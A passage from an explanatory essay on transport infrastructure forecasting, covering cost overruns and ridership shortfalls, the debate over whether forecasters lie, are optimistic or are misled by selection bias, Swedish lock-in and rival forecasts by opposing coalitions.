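Interviewees who lost their jobs had reason to think badly of their employers, and outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts against the original model runs. The consultants who admitted to adjusting results are more credible, because the admission reflected badly on them. Even so, Wachs's interviews can show that the practice existed but not how common it was, since forecasters who had done honest work would have had little to tell him.

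Lave described how a forecaster could produce the forecast a client wants without inventing data, by choosing favourable values for several settings at once, such as how strongly passengers dislike changing trains. One experienced forecaster called this "compound optimism". The promoter of the imaginary tunnel used the same method.

But Lave thought idealists did this too. He imagined a city planner who believes in public transport and finds the passenger forecast disappointingly low. The planner decides the income assumption must have been too high, cuts it by 20% and finds the new forecast much more reasonable. Luci Yamamoto, former editor of Access Magazine, argued in the magazine's *No Lying Game* that sincere conviction of this kind was more widespread than lying. If so, clients can get flattering forecasts without asking for them, by hiring people who already believe in the project.

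Dallas Area Rapid Transit (DART) asked voters to approve a 91-mile, $2.6 billion rail system, which they eventually rejected. DART's own analyses indicated that the trains would carry only slightly more people than the existing buses would with no improvements. In *Deception in Dallas* (1990), John Kain, who chaired Harvard's economics department, wrote that DART tried to conceal these findings. After a citizens' group obtained their release, he wrote, DART tried to mislead voters about what the findings meant and published cost-effectiveness figures based on earlier passenger forecasts that were clearly wrong.

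DART already had a favourable forecast at that stage and could choose to publish it, so it did not need a forecaster to falsify anything. The Dallas case also suggests that competition for federal grants is not the only source of pressure. According to D Magazine, DART had presented its original plan in 1983 as needing no federal money, so it had to persuade local taxpayers. Kain also claimed that similar abuses occurred in virtually every metropolitan area, in America and abroad, but one well-documented case is not enough to establish that.

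Later interviews come mostly from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher. In ENR, an American construction magazine, he quoted a traffic forecaster who said that the minister presses his advisers, the advisers press the consultants, and "the forecasts get 'talked up'". He and the consultancy Cowi also interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. One manager said that most decent consultants would write off an obviously bad project, but that there was a "grey zone" in which they had an incentive to keep projects alive. A planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but added that it was difficult to tell the politicians, who knew that a high cost reduced their chance of national funding.

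The manager's remark fits the payoff comparison better than stories of wholesale fabrication do. A consultant who recommends a hopeless railway risks embarrassment, but it is hard to blame one who gives a marginal railway a benefit-cost ratio of 1.1 when 0.9 is just as defensible.

Flyvbjerg says he came under pressure himself. In Saïd Business School's *When the Danish government sent their chief planner to threaten me*, he recalls a lunch in Copenhagen with a senior planning official shortly after winning a large public research grant. The official congratulated him, then said that if the results reflected badly on the government, he would make sure the money dried up. Flyvbjerg suspected the threat was a response to his public criticism of the Great Belt project, a rail tunnel and two bridges between Danish islands. Its managers put the cost overrun at 29%, and he put it at 55%, a figure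 Denmark's National Audit Office later confirmed. He does not name the official, and the account is his alone. If it is accurate, people who check forecasts can come under pressure as well as those who make them.

### The American railways

In 1989 the federal transit agency published Pickrell's comparison of ten new urban rail projects with the forecasts that local officials had when they chose them. He adjusted the construction costs for inflation and asked each local agency to review the data. The results, as Pickrell (1991) gave them in *Are They Fulfilling Their Promise*, were these:

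| Project | Forecast weekday riders | Actual weekday riders | Riders against forecast | Construction cost against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 569,600 | 411,600 | −28% | +83% |
| Atlanta | No forecast | 184,500 | – | +58% |
| Baltimore | 103,000 | 42,600 | −59% | +60% |
| Miami metro | 239,900 | 35,400 | −85% | +33% |
| Buffalo | 92,000 | 29,200 | −68% | +51% |
| Pittsburgh | 90,500 | 30,600 | −66% | −11% |
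| Portland | 42,500 | 19,700 | −54% | +55% |
| Sacramento | 50,000 | 14,400 | −71% | +13% |
| Miami people mover | 41,000 | 10,800 | −74% | +106% |
| Detroit people mover | 67,700 | 11,300 | −83% | +50% |

Passenger numbers were an average of 65% below forecast on the nine projects that had a passenger forecast, and the ten projects cost an average of 50% more than forecast.

Pickrell then tested whether wrong assumptions about the future explained the shortfall in riders. For eight of the cities, he compared the assumptions behind the passenger forecast, such as population, jobs, fares and parking charges, with what happened. He multiplied each error by an elasticity, the percentage by which ridership changes when that factor changes by 1%, and chose elasticities that would explain as much of the shortfall as possible. In every city except Buffalo, the errors explained less than half of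 it. Miami had 3% more people and 11% more downtown jobs than forecast, but 85% fewer metro riders. It had also cut feeder buses to about 40% of the planned number, but that still left a large part of the shortfall unexplained. Pickrell thought the rest came from faults in the models, in how people used them, or possibly in how they reported the results.

Transit agencies objected strongly. In *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair*, Simon (1991), a senior planner at the Los Angeles transit agency, argued that Pickrell had used early drafts, although the federal government committed its money on the basis of later and better estimates. Portland had finished its line $7.5 million under the budget in its final funding agreement. Pickrell replied that he was testing the forecasts on which local officials had acted. Both comparisons are legitimate, but Pickrell's is better for detecting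 pressure from clients, because they need a flattering estimate only until officials have chosen.

Simon also argued that Portland had enlarged its project after the draft. By Pickrell's figures, the line gained 0.7 miles, three stations and about a mile of double track. The enlargement was real, but hardly enough to explain a 55% overrun.

Simon's complaint about dates was more serious, because Pickrell had compared some forecasts for 1995 or 2000 with ridership in the late 1980s. Simon noted that ridership in Buffalo was growing by more than 10% a year and would double by the forecast year if that growth continued. But doubling Pickrell's count gives 58,400 riders, still more than a third below the forecast. The early dates exaggerated the shortfall, but ridership remained well below forecast years later. When the Federal Transit Administration counted again in 2007, the ten projects averaged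 42% of their forecasts and none had exceeded 76%, according to its *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021).

Simon quoted a speaker at an industry meeting who doubted that Portland's officials would have voted differently if they had expected the line to cost $210 million instead of $172 million. The speaker may well have been right, since the officials had other reasons to want a railway. For example, the rival busway would have sent more than 500 buses an hour into a downtown mall with room for 260. But even if the forecast made no difference to the officials, it could help them persuade the federal government and the public, so they still had a reason to prefer a favorable one.

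Sacramento was the first of the nine projects on which the federal government tried to cap its contribution at a fixed sum, so that local taxpayers would pay for any overrun. Construction cost 13% more than forecast, the smallest overrun of the nine. The cap gave no one a reason to forecast ridership carefully, and ridership was 71% below forecast. One city is weak evidence, but the pattern is what the payoff comparison would predict.

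American rail promoters compete for grants project by project, but road agencies typically receive a block of money to divide up, so they have less need to make a project look better than its rivals. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects*, found that traffic on 183 road projects in several countries averaged 9.5% more than forecast, with overestimates about as common as underestimates. The rail forecasts they studied were strongly inflated. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo attribute much of the difference to funding. They add that agencies build roads more often and so have more chances to learn from their mistakes. That learning would produce the same pattern even without pressure from clients.

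American rail forecasts have since improved. The average project reached 67% of its passenger forecast in the federal agency's 2003 study, 72% in its 2007 study and 92% in its latest, which covered projects that opened between 2007 and 2015. Some of the last gain comes from an easier test, because the latest study used forecasts for the opening year and the earlier ones used forecasts for twenty years ahead. The average also gives every project equal weight, so large misses have little effect on it. Together, the projects in the latest study carried 83% of the riders forecast, and the rail extension towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, carried 32,100 against a forecast of 69,600. Local promoters supplied the forecasts throughout this period, so a forecast can be good even when the client has a stake in the result.

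### Toll roads and the Clem7 tunnel

Private toll roads are a useful test because different clients want different things from a traffic forecast. A government usually auctions the right to build and run the road, and a bidder who expects more traffic can offer better terms. If that government has a history of renegotiating contracts, the bidder can also hope for help if traffic falls short. The banks that lend to the winner want a cautious forecast, because they earn only their interest however heavy the traffic is, but may lose the loan if there is too little. They therefore ask for an investment-grade forecast, made to the standard that lenders require, like the one for a planned bridge over the Columbia River between Oregon and Washington.

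Robert Bain led a series of studies of toll-road forecasts for the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's between 2002 and 2005. The last covered 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* (Harvey, 2019) reports that first-year traffic averaged 0.77 of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If the ratios follow a bell curve, fewer than one road in five reached its forecast. The average had risen only to 0.80 by the fifth year, although promoters often explain a poor first year by saying that drivers need time to discover a new road.

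For roads without tolls, the average was 0.96. Slides from a forecasting symposium, published by the Australian government's transport research bureau, BITRE (2019), show the same contrast. Errors on toll-free roads fell evenly on both sides of the average, while forecasts for toll roads tended to be too high. Traffic on five Australian toll roads averaged 45% below forecast.

Pressure from bidders for high forecasts could explain this, but there are at least two innocent explanations. One is selection bias, since the bidder with the most inflated forecast tends to win the auction. Models may also underestimate how many drivers will avoid a toll. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2014) gives the example of Sydney's Cross City Tunnel, which opened in 2005 with about a third of the forecast traffic. Traffic jumped immediately when the operator suspended the toll for five weeks.

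Comparing a forecast made for a road's bidder with one made for its lenders can separate these explanations, because the client changes while the road stays the same. Comparing a toll road with a toll-free road cannot, because they differ in price as well as in client. Bain was cautious about the cause. In the slide presentation *Travel Demand Forecasts*, Bain (2016) labelled the error "optimism bias" and put strategic misrepresentation beside it in brackets, followed by two question marks.

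Toll roads differ from public railways in that investors who lose money can sue. Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane, failed financially, and Frontier Economics reported that people saw over-optimistic traffic forecasts as the main cause. Investors brought a class action against the firm that had forecast the tunnel's traffic and revenue. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) cites press reports of the case from 2011 and 2012.

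A lawsuit on that scale could change the consultant's calculation. In the earlier example, it would take a penalty of about $90 million to cancel a $5 million gain, and investors in a failed tunnel can easily lose more than that. Investors can base a claim on a forecast they relied on when they bought shares, but Buffalo's taxpayers bought no shares, and it is hard to see whom they could have sued. Lave proposed making consultants put up a bond, so that they would lose their fees if a forecast missed by more than an agreed percentage.

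### Reasons to forecast honestly

Planners and engineers belong to professional bodies whose codes require honest advice. These codes give a forecaster grounds to refuse an instruction and make it more awkward for a client to give one, but they do not replace the income of someone who loses the job for refusing. Wachs described many forecasters as deeply distressed by their position and thought they needed better ethical guidance.

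Reputation should matter more to a firm that hopes to stay in business for decades. *How accurate are toll road forecasts*, by the consultancy Steer Davies Gleave, reports that most of the firm's own toll-road forecasts came within 5% of actual traffic and that they show no obvious bias. The sample was small and the firm was advertising its services, but its decision to advertise accuracy suggests that some clients want it. Lenders probably do, but a city trying to win a grant may prefer a firm with a reputation for getting projects approved.

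The American government tried to give contractors more reason to forecast accurately. The Federal Transit Administration's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) was the first in a planned annual series on how well contractors had estimated cost and ridership. It was meant to inform the local promoters who hire them, but these promoters had the least reason to avoid optimistic forecasters. The bad publicity from Pickrell's report seems to have fallen on the federal programme rather than on promoters or their contractors. A transit professional told Voulgaris (2019) that the report had left the programme with a reputation that it "has struggled to shake".

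Some forecasts also fail because conditions change or because other parties don't do what they promised. The Federal Transit Administration found that wrong assumptions about population and jobs contributed to half of the large ridership errors among the more recent American rail projects. In a few cases local agencies had not made the bus changes that the forecast assumed, and in one case they had not built other planned lines. Consultants can hardly be blamed when a client promises bus changes and then doesn't make them.

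Buffalo is the clearest case among Pickrell's railways. Forecasters expected 645,000 people in the area the line would serve and 71,000 jobs downtown, but there were 536,000 people and 50,900 jobs. Together with the other errors in the forecasters' assumptions, these errors accounted for the whole shortfall in riders. Lave thought Pickrell was too generous, because a forecaster who wants more passengers can assume a bigger city. To judge whether Buffalo's forecasters did this, we would need to know what demographers with no stake in the railway were predicting for the city at the time.

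## Whether the record of errors shows deception

Nobody can tell from the cost of one railway whether its forecasters lied, were too optimistic or had bad luck. A few hundred projects are more informative, because honest and deliberate errors might leave different patterns. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark collected data on that many and concluded that the pattern pointed to lying. Their critics mostly accept that overruns are common but dispute whether they reveal anything about the forecasters' honesty.

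### The 2002 study

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. The projects were in 20 countries and were completed between 1927 and 1998. They cost between $1.5 million and $8.5 billion, and many were far too small to count as megaprojects. In constant prices, 86% of the 258 projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

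| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30% |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39% |

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that these errors came from lying by ruling out other explanations. They first considered technical ones, such as poor data, weak models and the difficulty of predicting the future. If those were the cause, they reasoned, about as many projects should have come in under the estimate as over it. If each project had an even chance of an overrun, about 222 overruns in 258 projects would happen far less than once in a thousand tries. Technical problems should also have faded as forecasters gained experience and better methods, but the estimates did not become more accurate over 70 years.

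They rejected optimism as an explanation on similar grounds. A forecaster might be too optimistic about a first or second project, but they found it implausible that a whole profession would stay too optimistic for decades without noticing. They thought self-interest explained the errors better, since promoters may have learned that understating costs works. That explanation also matched what forecasters had told Martin Wachs in interviews, although Wachs described most of his evidence as circumstantial.

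Some of the people Wachs interviewed understated costs to save public money, because they believed a generous budget encourages contractors to spend it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that a false estimate can get a bad project built, or push aside a better one, and so is more likely to waste money than to save it.

They wrote in their abstract that error could not explain the underestimates and that lying explained them best. They were more careful in the article itself, where they did not claim "final proof that lying is the main cause". They thought the next step was to ask a large number of forecasters and promoters about their intentions.

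"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" reports no statistically significant trend in cost overruns, either among the 111 projects whose year of decision was known or among 246 projects tested by year of completion. This is weaker evidence than it looks that forecasters failed to learn, because overruns vary so much from project to project that both tests could miss a moderate improvement.

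The Channel Tunnel shows how hard it is to infer intentions from a bad estimate. In 1987 Eurotunnel, the company that owned the project, told investors that 10% "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues treated the statement as deception, because the prospectus presented a best case as if it were the expected one. The directors may have known that, but they may also have believed the allowance was reasonable, since they had consulted the body that monitored the project.

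### What selection does to honest forecasts

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, disputed the assumption that honest errors would balance. Errors can balance across all proposed projects and still be one-sided among those built, because a project with an overly favorable estimate is more likely to be approved. Economists who study auctions call this selection bias the winner's curse.

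In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, each candidate project has a true payoff X, which nobody learns unless the project goes ahead, and a forecast Y. In the simplest version, Y equals X plus random noise that averages zero, so the forecasts are right on average. The government builds the project if Y exceeds a threshold c. They also allow other considerations to affect the choice, as long as a higher forecast makes approval more likely.

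They proved that forecasts exceed true payoffs on average among the projects that get built, and that raising the threshold widens this gap. They also proved that if the noise simply adds to the true payoff, the gap is smaller for projects that turn out well than for those that turn out badly, and that if better projects tend to get higher forecasts, the chosen projects are still better on average than the candidates as a whole, by a margin that grows with the threshold.

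Their proofs do not require any particular distribution. If X and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, a standard formula gives the size of the gap:

Average error among chosen projects = (σₑ² ÷ σ_Y) × [φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (c − μ) ÷ σ_Y

Here μ is the average payoff of all candidates, σₑ is the standard deviation of the noise, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the forecasts. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The term in square brackets, called the inverse Mills ratio, rises as the government becomes choosier.

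Suppose the true payoffs and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and c equals the average payoff, so the government builds half the candidates. Then σ_Y is the square root of 2, or 1.41, and z is 0. The inverse Mills ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80, and the average error is (1 ÷ 1.41) × 0.80, or 0.56. If one unit is $100 million, the average finished project falls $56 million short of its forecast, even though nobody lied and the forecasts for all the candidates were correct on average.

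| Share of candidates built | Forecast payoff, above average | True payoff, above average | Apparent bias | Built projects that disappoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 28% | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 95% |

In this example, a government that built 28% of its candidate projects would see 86% of those it built disappoint, the same share that ran over budget in the 2002 study. The match proves nothing about real governments, because the example assumes as much noise as there are real differences between projects. With half as much noise and half the candidates built, the apparent bias drops from 0.56 to 0.18. But the example does show that one-sided errors do not rule out honest forecasting.

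Eliasson and Fosgerau then used more realistic numbers, from 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true values, generated forecasts by adding random errors to them, picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios, and repeated this many times. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by about as much. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures were around 30%.

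Stiffer competition made the errors larger. Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list until it had 4,610 candidates, set the standard deviation at 40% and chose one project in ten. The estimated costs of the chosen projects were then almost 40% too low and the estimated benefits almost 30% too high. Making the candidates more alike also increased the errors, because noise then had more influence on which projects were chosen.

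Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce errors as large as those researchers usually find. Eliasson and Fosgerau still wrote that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and that they could refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

### Whether governments choose by the forecasts

Selection bias can arise, and lying to win approval makes sense, only if forecasts influence what governments build. Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, doubted that forecasts have much influence in Norway. They cited a study of Norwegian road priorities which found that costs and benefits mattered only marginally, and that politicians cared more about sharing roads fairly between regions and about projects with strong local sponsors.

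In Kristiansand, planners recommended a cheap version of a road. The city council wanted a more expensive one that would be better for the urban environment, and the national authorities sided with the council. An evaluation of eight Norwegian road projects found that five had cost less than estimated and seven had brought larger benefits than forecast. Eight projects is a small sample, but promoters who distorted forecasts to win approval would have underestimated costs and overestimated benefits.

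Eliasson and Fosgerau knew of the evidence that benefit-cost ratios sometimes have little influence. They answered that predicted costs almost always matter because money is short, and that many ideas are dropped before anyone publishes a forecast for them. Both points are plausible, but the early screening is hard to test because it leaves few records.

Roads don't fit either explanation well. In the 2002 sample, they cost 20% more than estimated on average, but in Flyvbjerg and his colleagues' larger 2005 study of traffic forecasts, they carried slightly more traffic than expected. If promoters were lying, or if governments were choosing roads by their benefit-cost ratios, traffic should have tended to fall short. This pattern would occur if governments looked mainly at costs, or if forecasters underestimated how quickly people would buy cars.

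Osland and Strand aimed their main criticism at a stronger claim, Flyvbjerg's "survival of the unfittest". In *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, his inaugural lecture at Delft University of Technology, Flyvbjerg (2007) argued that the projects that look best on paper are the ones with the most understated costs and the most overstated benefits, so the worst projects get built. Osland and Strand pointed out that testing this would require data on the rejected projects, which Flyvbjerg did not have.

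The selection model supports part of his claim. In the example with equal standard deviations, a project forecast to be 2 units above the average will typically turn out 1 unit above it, and a project forecast to be 1 unit above will typically turn out half a unit above. The project with the higher forecast falls further short of it but is still the better one to build. For the unfittest to survive, bad projects would need much more inflated forecasts than good ones. That could easily happen, because promoters of weak projects have more to hide.

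Osland and Strand also thought that the theory of deception was hard to refute. Planners who admit to lying confirm it, and a believer in the theory can conclude that those who deny it are lying to the researcher too. They also objected that the theory did not allow for planners with different motives or for institutions that reward honesty, even though Flyvbjerg was proposing reforms that would change planners' incentives. The complaint about institutions is a little unfair, because Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had suggested in 2002 that the way governments fund roads might explain why road projects had smaller overruns.

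### The 2018 exchange

The two sides had real disagreements, but the dispute turned bitter when two construction researchers in Australia, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the methods and conclusions of the 2002 study. Forster (2018), in the trade press report *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes their view that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had "fooled many people". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and twelve colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, accusing the critics of "statistical ineptitude".

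One dispute was about the baseline for measuring cost overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the budget at contract signing, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that this baseline is right for judging a contractor, but that measuring from the estimate at the decision to build shows whether the people who approved the project were well informed. Pickrell had made the same argument, which is sound, to defend his comparison of American railways.

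The critics made a better point when they noted that no international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be at the decision to build. One government may approve a sketch and another a nearly finished design. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conceded this but argued that percentage overruns remain comparable, and that researchers can study the differences between countries as possible causes of overruns. But researchers can do so only if they know how detailed each estimate was. Otherwise, a country that approves projects early in the design process will appear to have worse forecasters.

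Much of the exchange concerned sampling. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that 258 projects did not represent the many thousands built over the same period, and calculated that the sample should have contained 383. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied, correctly, that the required sample size hardly depends on the size of a large population. They also pointed out that the 2002 study had described its sample as probably unrepresentative. They expected true overruns to be worse than the sample showed, because it included every project with usable data and managers of badly run projects are less likely to release data. Swedish road projects in data from the country's auditor general had higher overruns than the road sample as a whole, which gave this some support.

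But they went too far in arguing that any sample size is adequate once a result is statistically significant. A significant result shows that the average overrun in the sample is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't show that the sample resembles other projects, and it doesn't correct selection bias, because a sample of finished projects leaves out rejected ones however large it is. Flyvbjerg's later datasets grew to 806 and then 2,062 projects, which makes the overruns more certain but doesn't clarify their cause. The 2018 reply still repeated the argument that honest errors would be close to random, five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown why they need not be.

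The critics offered a rival dataset of 836 transport projects, from a study by Terrill and Danks of the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. According to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 66% of these projects finished on or under budget. The reply gave strong reasons to doubt this figure. Terrill and Danks had assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects that lacked data on early costs. They had also removed 56 projects with very large overruns from one of their two datasets. The other dataset covered 51 projects that they had researched by hand. Of these, 65% ran over budget, and the average overrun was 52%.

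The two sides disagreed most about changes of scope, meaning additions or alterations to what a project includes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui thought that most overruns come from such changes between the first idea and completion. When planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, they were arguably building a different project from the one in the estimate. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that scope grows on project after project, so a planner who doesn't allow for it has made a forecasting error. In their view, the "root cause" of the overrun is the planner's bias, which additions such as the fences only reveal.

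Both accounts can be true of different additions. If a railway obviously needs safe crossings, leaving them out of the estimate is an error or a trick. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues described the trick in 2002 as "salami tactics", in which promoters reveal a project's costs a little at a time. But if a council decides five years later to pay for wider pavements, the forecaster may have done nothing wrong. This distinction is lost in the argument about root causes, where almost any later cost becomes evidence of bias because somebody could have allowed for it.

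The critics wanted the project records to be public so that others could reproduce the results. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors agreed in principle, but said that the organisations that supply the data often insist on non-disclosure agreements. Without these agreements, the researchers probably could not get the figures at all. But the agreements also prevent outsiders from checking how the researchers chose the baseline for each project, or testing whether the errors follow the pattern that selection would produce.

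Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also complained that "error or lie", the subtitle of the 2002 study, was a false choice. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that delusion and deception can occur together, which was a change of position. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had rejected optimism as a primary cause because professionals would have learned from their mistakes. By 2018 he and his co-authors were naming psychological as well as political bias as the root cause. They cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people underestimate costs and delays even when they have experience of similar tasks. If experienced people can stay too optimistic for decades, the 2002 argument that the underestimates were lies loses one of its main steps. The critics accepted that deception sometimes influences early estimates, but the two sides still disagreed about how often.

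### Lock-in and the Swedish evidence

Most studies of overruns start from finished projects and look back for an estimate. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) instead follows every project that entered Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 onwards and appeared in at least two of them, a total of 292 investments, some still unfinished. Eliasson works for both Linköping University and the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds the projects. This gave him unusually good access to the records, but it also meant he was judging his own employer's estimates.

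A Swedish project normally enters the twelve-year plan at an early stage, moves to a later planning stage, and then joins a list of projects ready for construction. The government must approve each move. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the plan and its readiness for construction, but by only about 7% after the go-ahead. In a second dataset of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs exceeded the estimate at the go-ahead by 4% on average and 1% at the median. All these figures are adjusted for construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation, so the increases were larger when adjusted only for general inflation.

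A minority of projects accounted for most of the cost growth during planning. Costs rose by no more than 20% in half of all projects and by less than 50% in three quarters. The most common change was close to zero. Eliasson inferred that early estimates give a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost, which is higher because a few projects cost far more than estimated.

Suppose a tunnel has a 70% chance of costing $1 billion, a 20% chance of costing $1.2 billion and a 10% chance of costing $3 billion. The most likely cost is $1 billion, but the average is $1.24 billion. An engineer who honestly gives the most likely figure for many such tunnels will have an average overrun of 24%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because only 30% of these tunnels would exceed the estimate, whereas about 70% of the Swedish projects became more expensive during planning.

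Eliasson blamed the growth on lock-in, which occurs when a project can in practice no longer be cancelled. Chantal Cantarelli and colleagues had described it in 2010 from two Dutch cases. The Swedish government can formally drop a project at every stage if its cost has risen too far, but each revision of the plan usually removes only a few projects, and often none. Voters resent losing a railway they think they have been promised, and towns may already be planning houses around its stations. The government therefore effectively decides to build a project when it adds it to the plan, before anyone has fixed the design or tested the soil.

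Lock-in can also raise costs. A municipality whose consent the project needs can demand a more expensive design because it knows the state will not abandon the project. Project managers have little reason to look for savings while they remain within the first estimate, and they come to care more about finishing the project than about whether it is still worth its price. People who will benefit from a project also have more reason to understate its cost, since their figure only has to be believed until the project enters the plan.

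The Swedish figures change the argument about baselines. A researcher who used the estimate at the formal go-ahead would find an average overrun of 4% or 7% and conclude that Sweden has little problem with overruns, but the figure is many times larger when measured from the real decision to build. Flyvbjerg agrees with his critic on this point. He and his co-authors noted in 2018 that the real decision often comes long before the formal one, and that overruns are typically much higher when measured from the earlier date.

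However, the timing of the growth does not identify its cause. If selection is responsible, the bias should appear after the government chooses between projects, which in Sweden happens when they enter the plan. Promoters who lie also do so to get their projects into the plan, and lose their motive once they succeed. Optimism would also fade during planning, as engineers replace guesses with measurements. Eliasson saw no reason for the Transport Administration to understate costs systematically, because its total budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects, but he thought outside promoters did have a reason. The government also sometimes orders the administration to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly.

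Eliasson thinks it may not matter much which explanation is right, because either way the remedy is to investigate more projects than the country can afford and cancel those that turn out badly. That is convincing as advice on choosing projects, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to penalise forecasters, because a fine for an error that came from selection would punish someone who had done the work properly.

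### Telling lying, optimism and selection apart

Flyvbjerg proposed in his Delft lecture that optimism explains more of the error where political pressure is low, and misrepresentation explains more where it is high. Researchers could check this by comparing errors on prominent projects with errors on obscure ones. But political pressure tends to come with competition for money, and tougher competition also increases selection bias. Larger errors on prominent projects would therefore be consistent with both misrepresentation and selection bias.

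Other comparisons would separate the three causes better. The table shows what researchers should find if each cause were acting alone.

| Comparison | Lying | Optimism | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecasts for all candidates, including rejected ones, against independent estimates | Official forecasts are more flattering | Official forecasts are more flattering | They agree on average |
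| Forecasts for projects that will go ahead whatever the forecast says, against results | Little bias | Bias | No bias |
| Private and published estimates made at the same time | Published ones are more flattering | They agree | They agree |
| Errors before and after promoters become liable for overruns | Errors shrink | Errors persist | Errors persist |

All of these tests have flaws. The true cost of a rejected project remains unknown, so researchers would have to compare its forecast with another estimate, ideally one based on the results of similar projects and not on the same engineers' assumptions. When projects go ahead regardless of their forecasts, nobody gains by distorting the numbers and the numbers do not affect which projects are chosen, so any remaining bias is probably optimism. But a minister who orders such a project may already have heard a flattering figure from its promoter.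 And a promoter who becomes liable for overruns may check the estimate more carefully, which would reduce honest errors as well as lies.

Eliasson and Fosgerau's third proposition can be tested on finished projects alone. If selection contributes to the forecast errors and the noise is additive, forecasts should be less inflated for projects that turned out well. The absence of this pattern would be evidence against selection as the main cause. Lying could also produce the pattern, because promoters of weak projects may exaggerate the most.

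Comparing private estimates with published ones gives the most direct evidence of lying in a particular case. If a promoter's own engineers expect a dam to cost $8 billion when the promoter publishes a figure of $6 billion, neither optimism nor selection accounts for the difference, although the two figures may cover different things. Private estimates usually stay inside the organisation unless an employee discloses them or an inquiry demands them. An inquiry can establish that someone misled the public about one dam, but inquiries tend to follow projects that have gone badly wrong, so their findings are a poor guide to how often this happens.

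## How opposing coalitions produce rival numbers

The argument about deception mostly concerns promoters, but a disputed project usually has at least two sets of forecasts. Opponents make or commission their own, which tends to favour their case as much as the official forecast favours the promoter's. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who have spent ten years fighting for or against a railway have firm views about lorries, landscapes and governments, and those views affect which assumptions they find reasonable.

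### Why evidence rarely changes a coalition's mind

The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the best-known account of such disputes in the 1980s and 1990s. In their framework, an advocacy coalition is a group of officials, firms, campaigners, researchers and journalists who share beliefs about a policy and act together over years. Members hardly ever change their deepest beliefs, such as how far nature should give way to growth, and rarely change their beliefs about the policy itself, such as that freight belongs on rails. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith called the rest "secondary" beliefs. These cover details such as how fast traffic will grow, and members give them up fairly easily, especially to protect beliefs they care about more.

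A forecast consists almost entirely of secondary beliefs, so a coalition can lose an argument about a forecast and still want the same outcome. Its members also tend to accept a study if they like its conclusion and to check it line by line if they do not. Promoters can hire experts to do the checking. Opponents rely more on volunteers, such as retired engineers and academics, who are not paid for their conclusions but have usually reached one before they volunteer.

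Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought coalitions could learn from each other, provided both had enough technical skill to criticise the other's work, the dispute was about details more than core beliefs, and experts from both sides had a forum where professional standards obliged them to answer one another. A change in core policy usually takes something more, such as an election, an economic crisis or a stalemate that neither side can bear.

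### Exact numbers and competing stories

The economist Charles Manski coined the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory predictions, each given as a single figure with no range. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) gives the example of the 2010 American health care reform. The Congressional Budget Office predicted that the reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, while Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted that it would raise them by $562 billion. Holtz-Eakin had started from different assumptions and did not dispute the office's arithmetic.

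When two experts disagree like this, both may be wrong, so splitting the difference or looking for the one who is right may not help. In the 1990s, one study estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1% through action in producer countries would cost $783 million, while a rival study estimated a few tens of millions. A National Research Council committee that Manski chaired found that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

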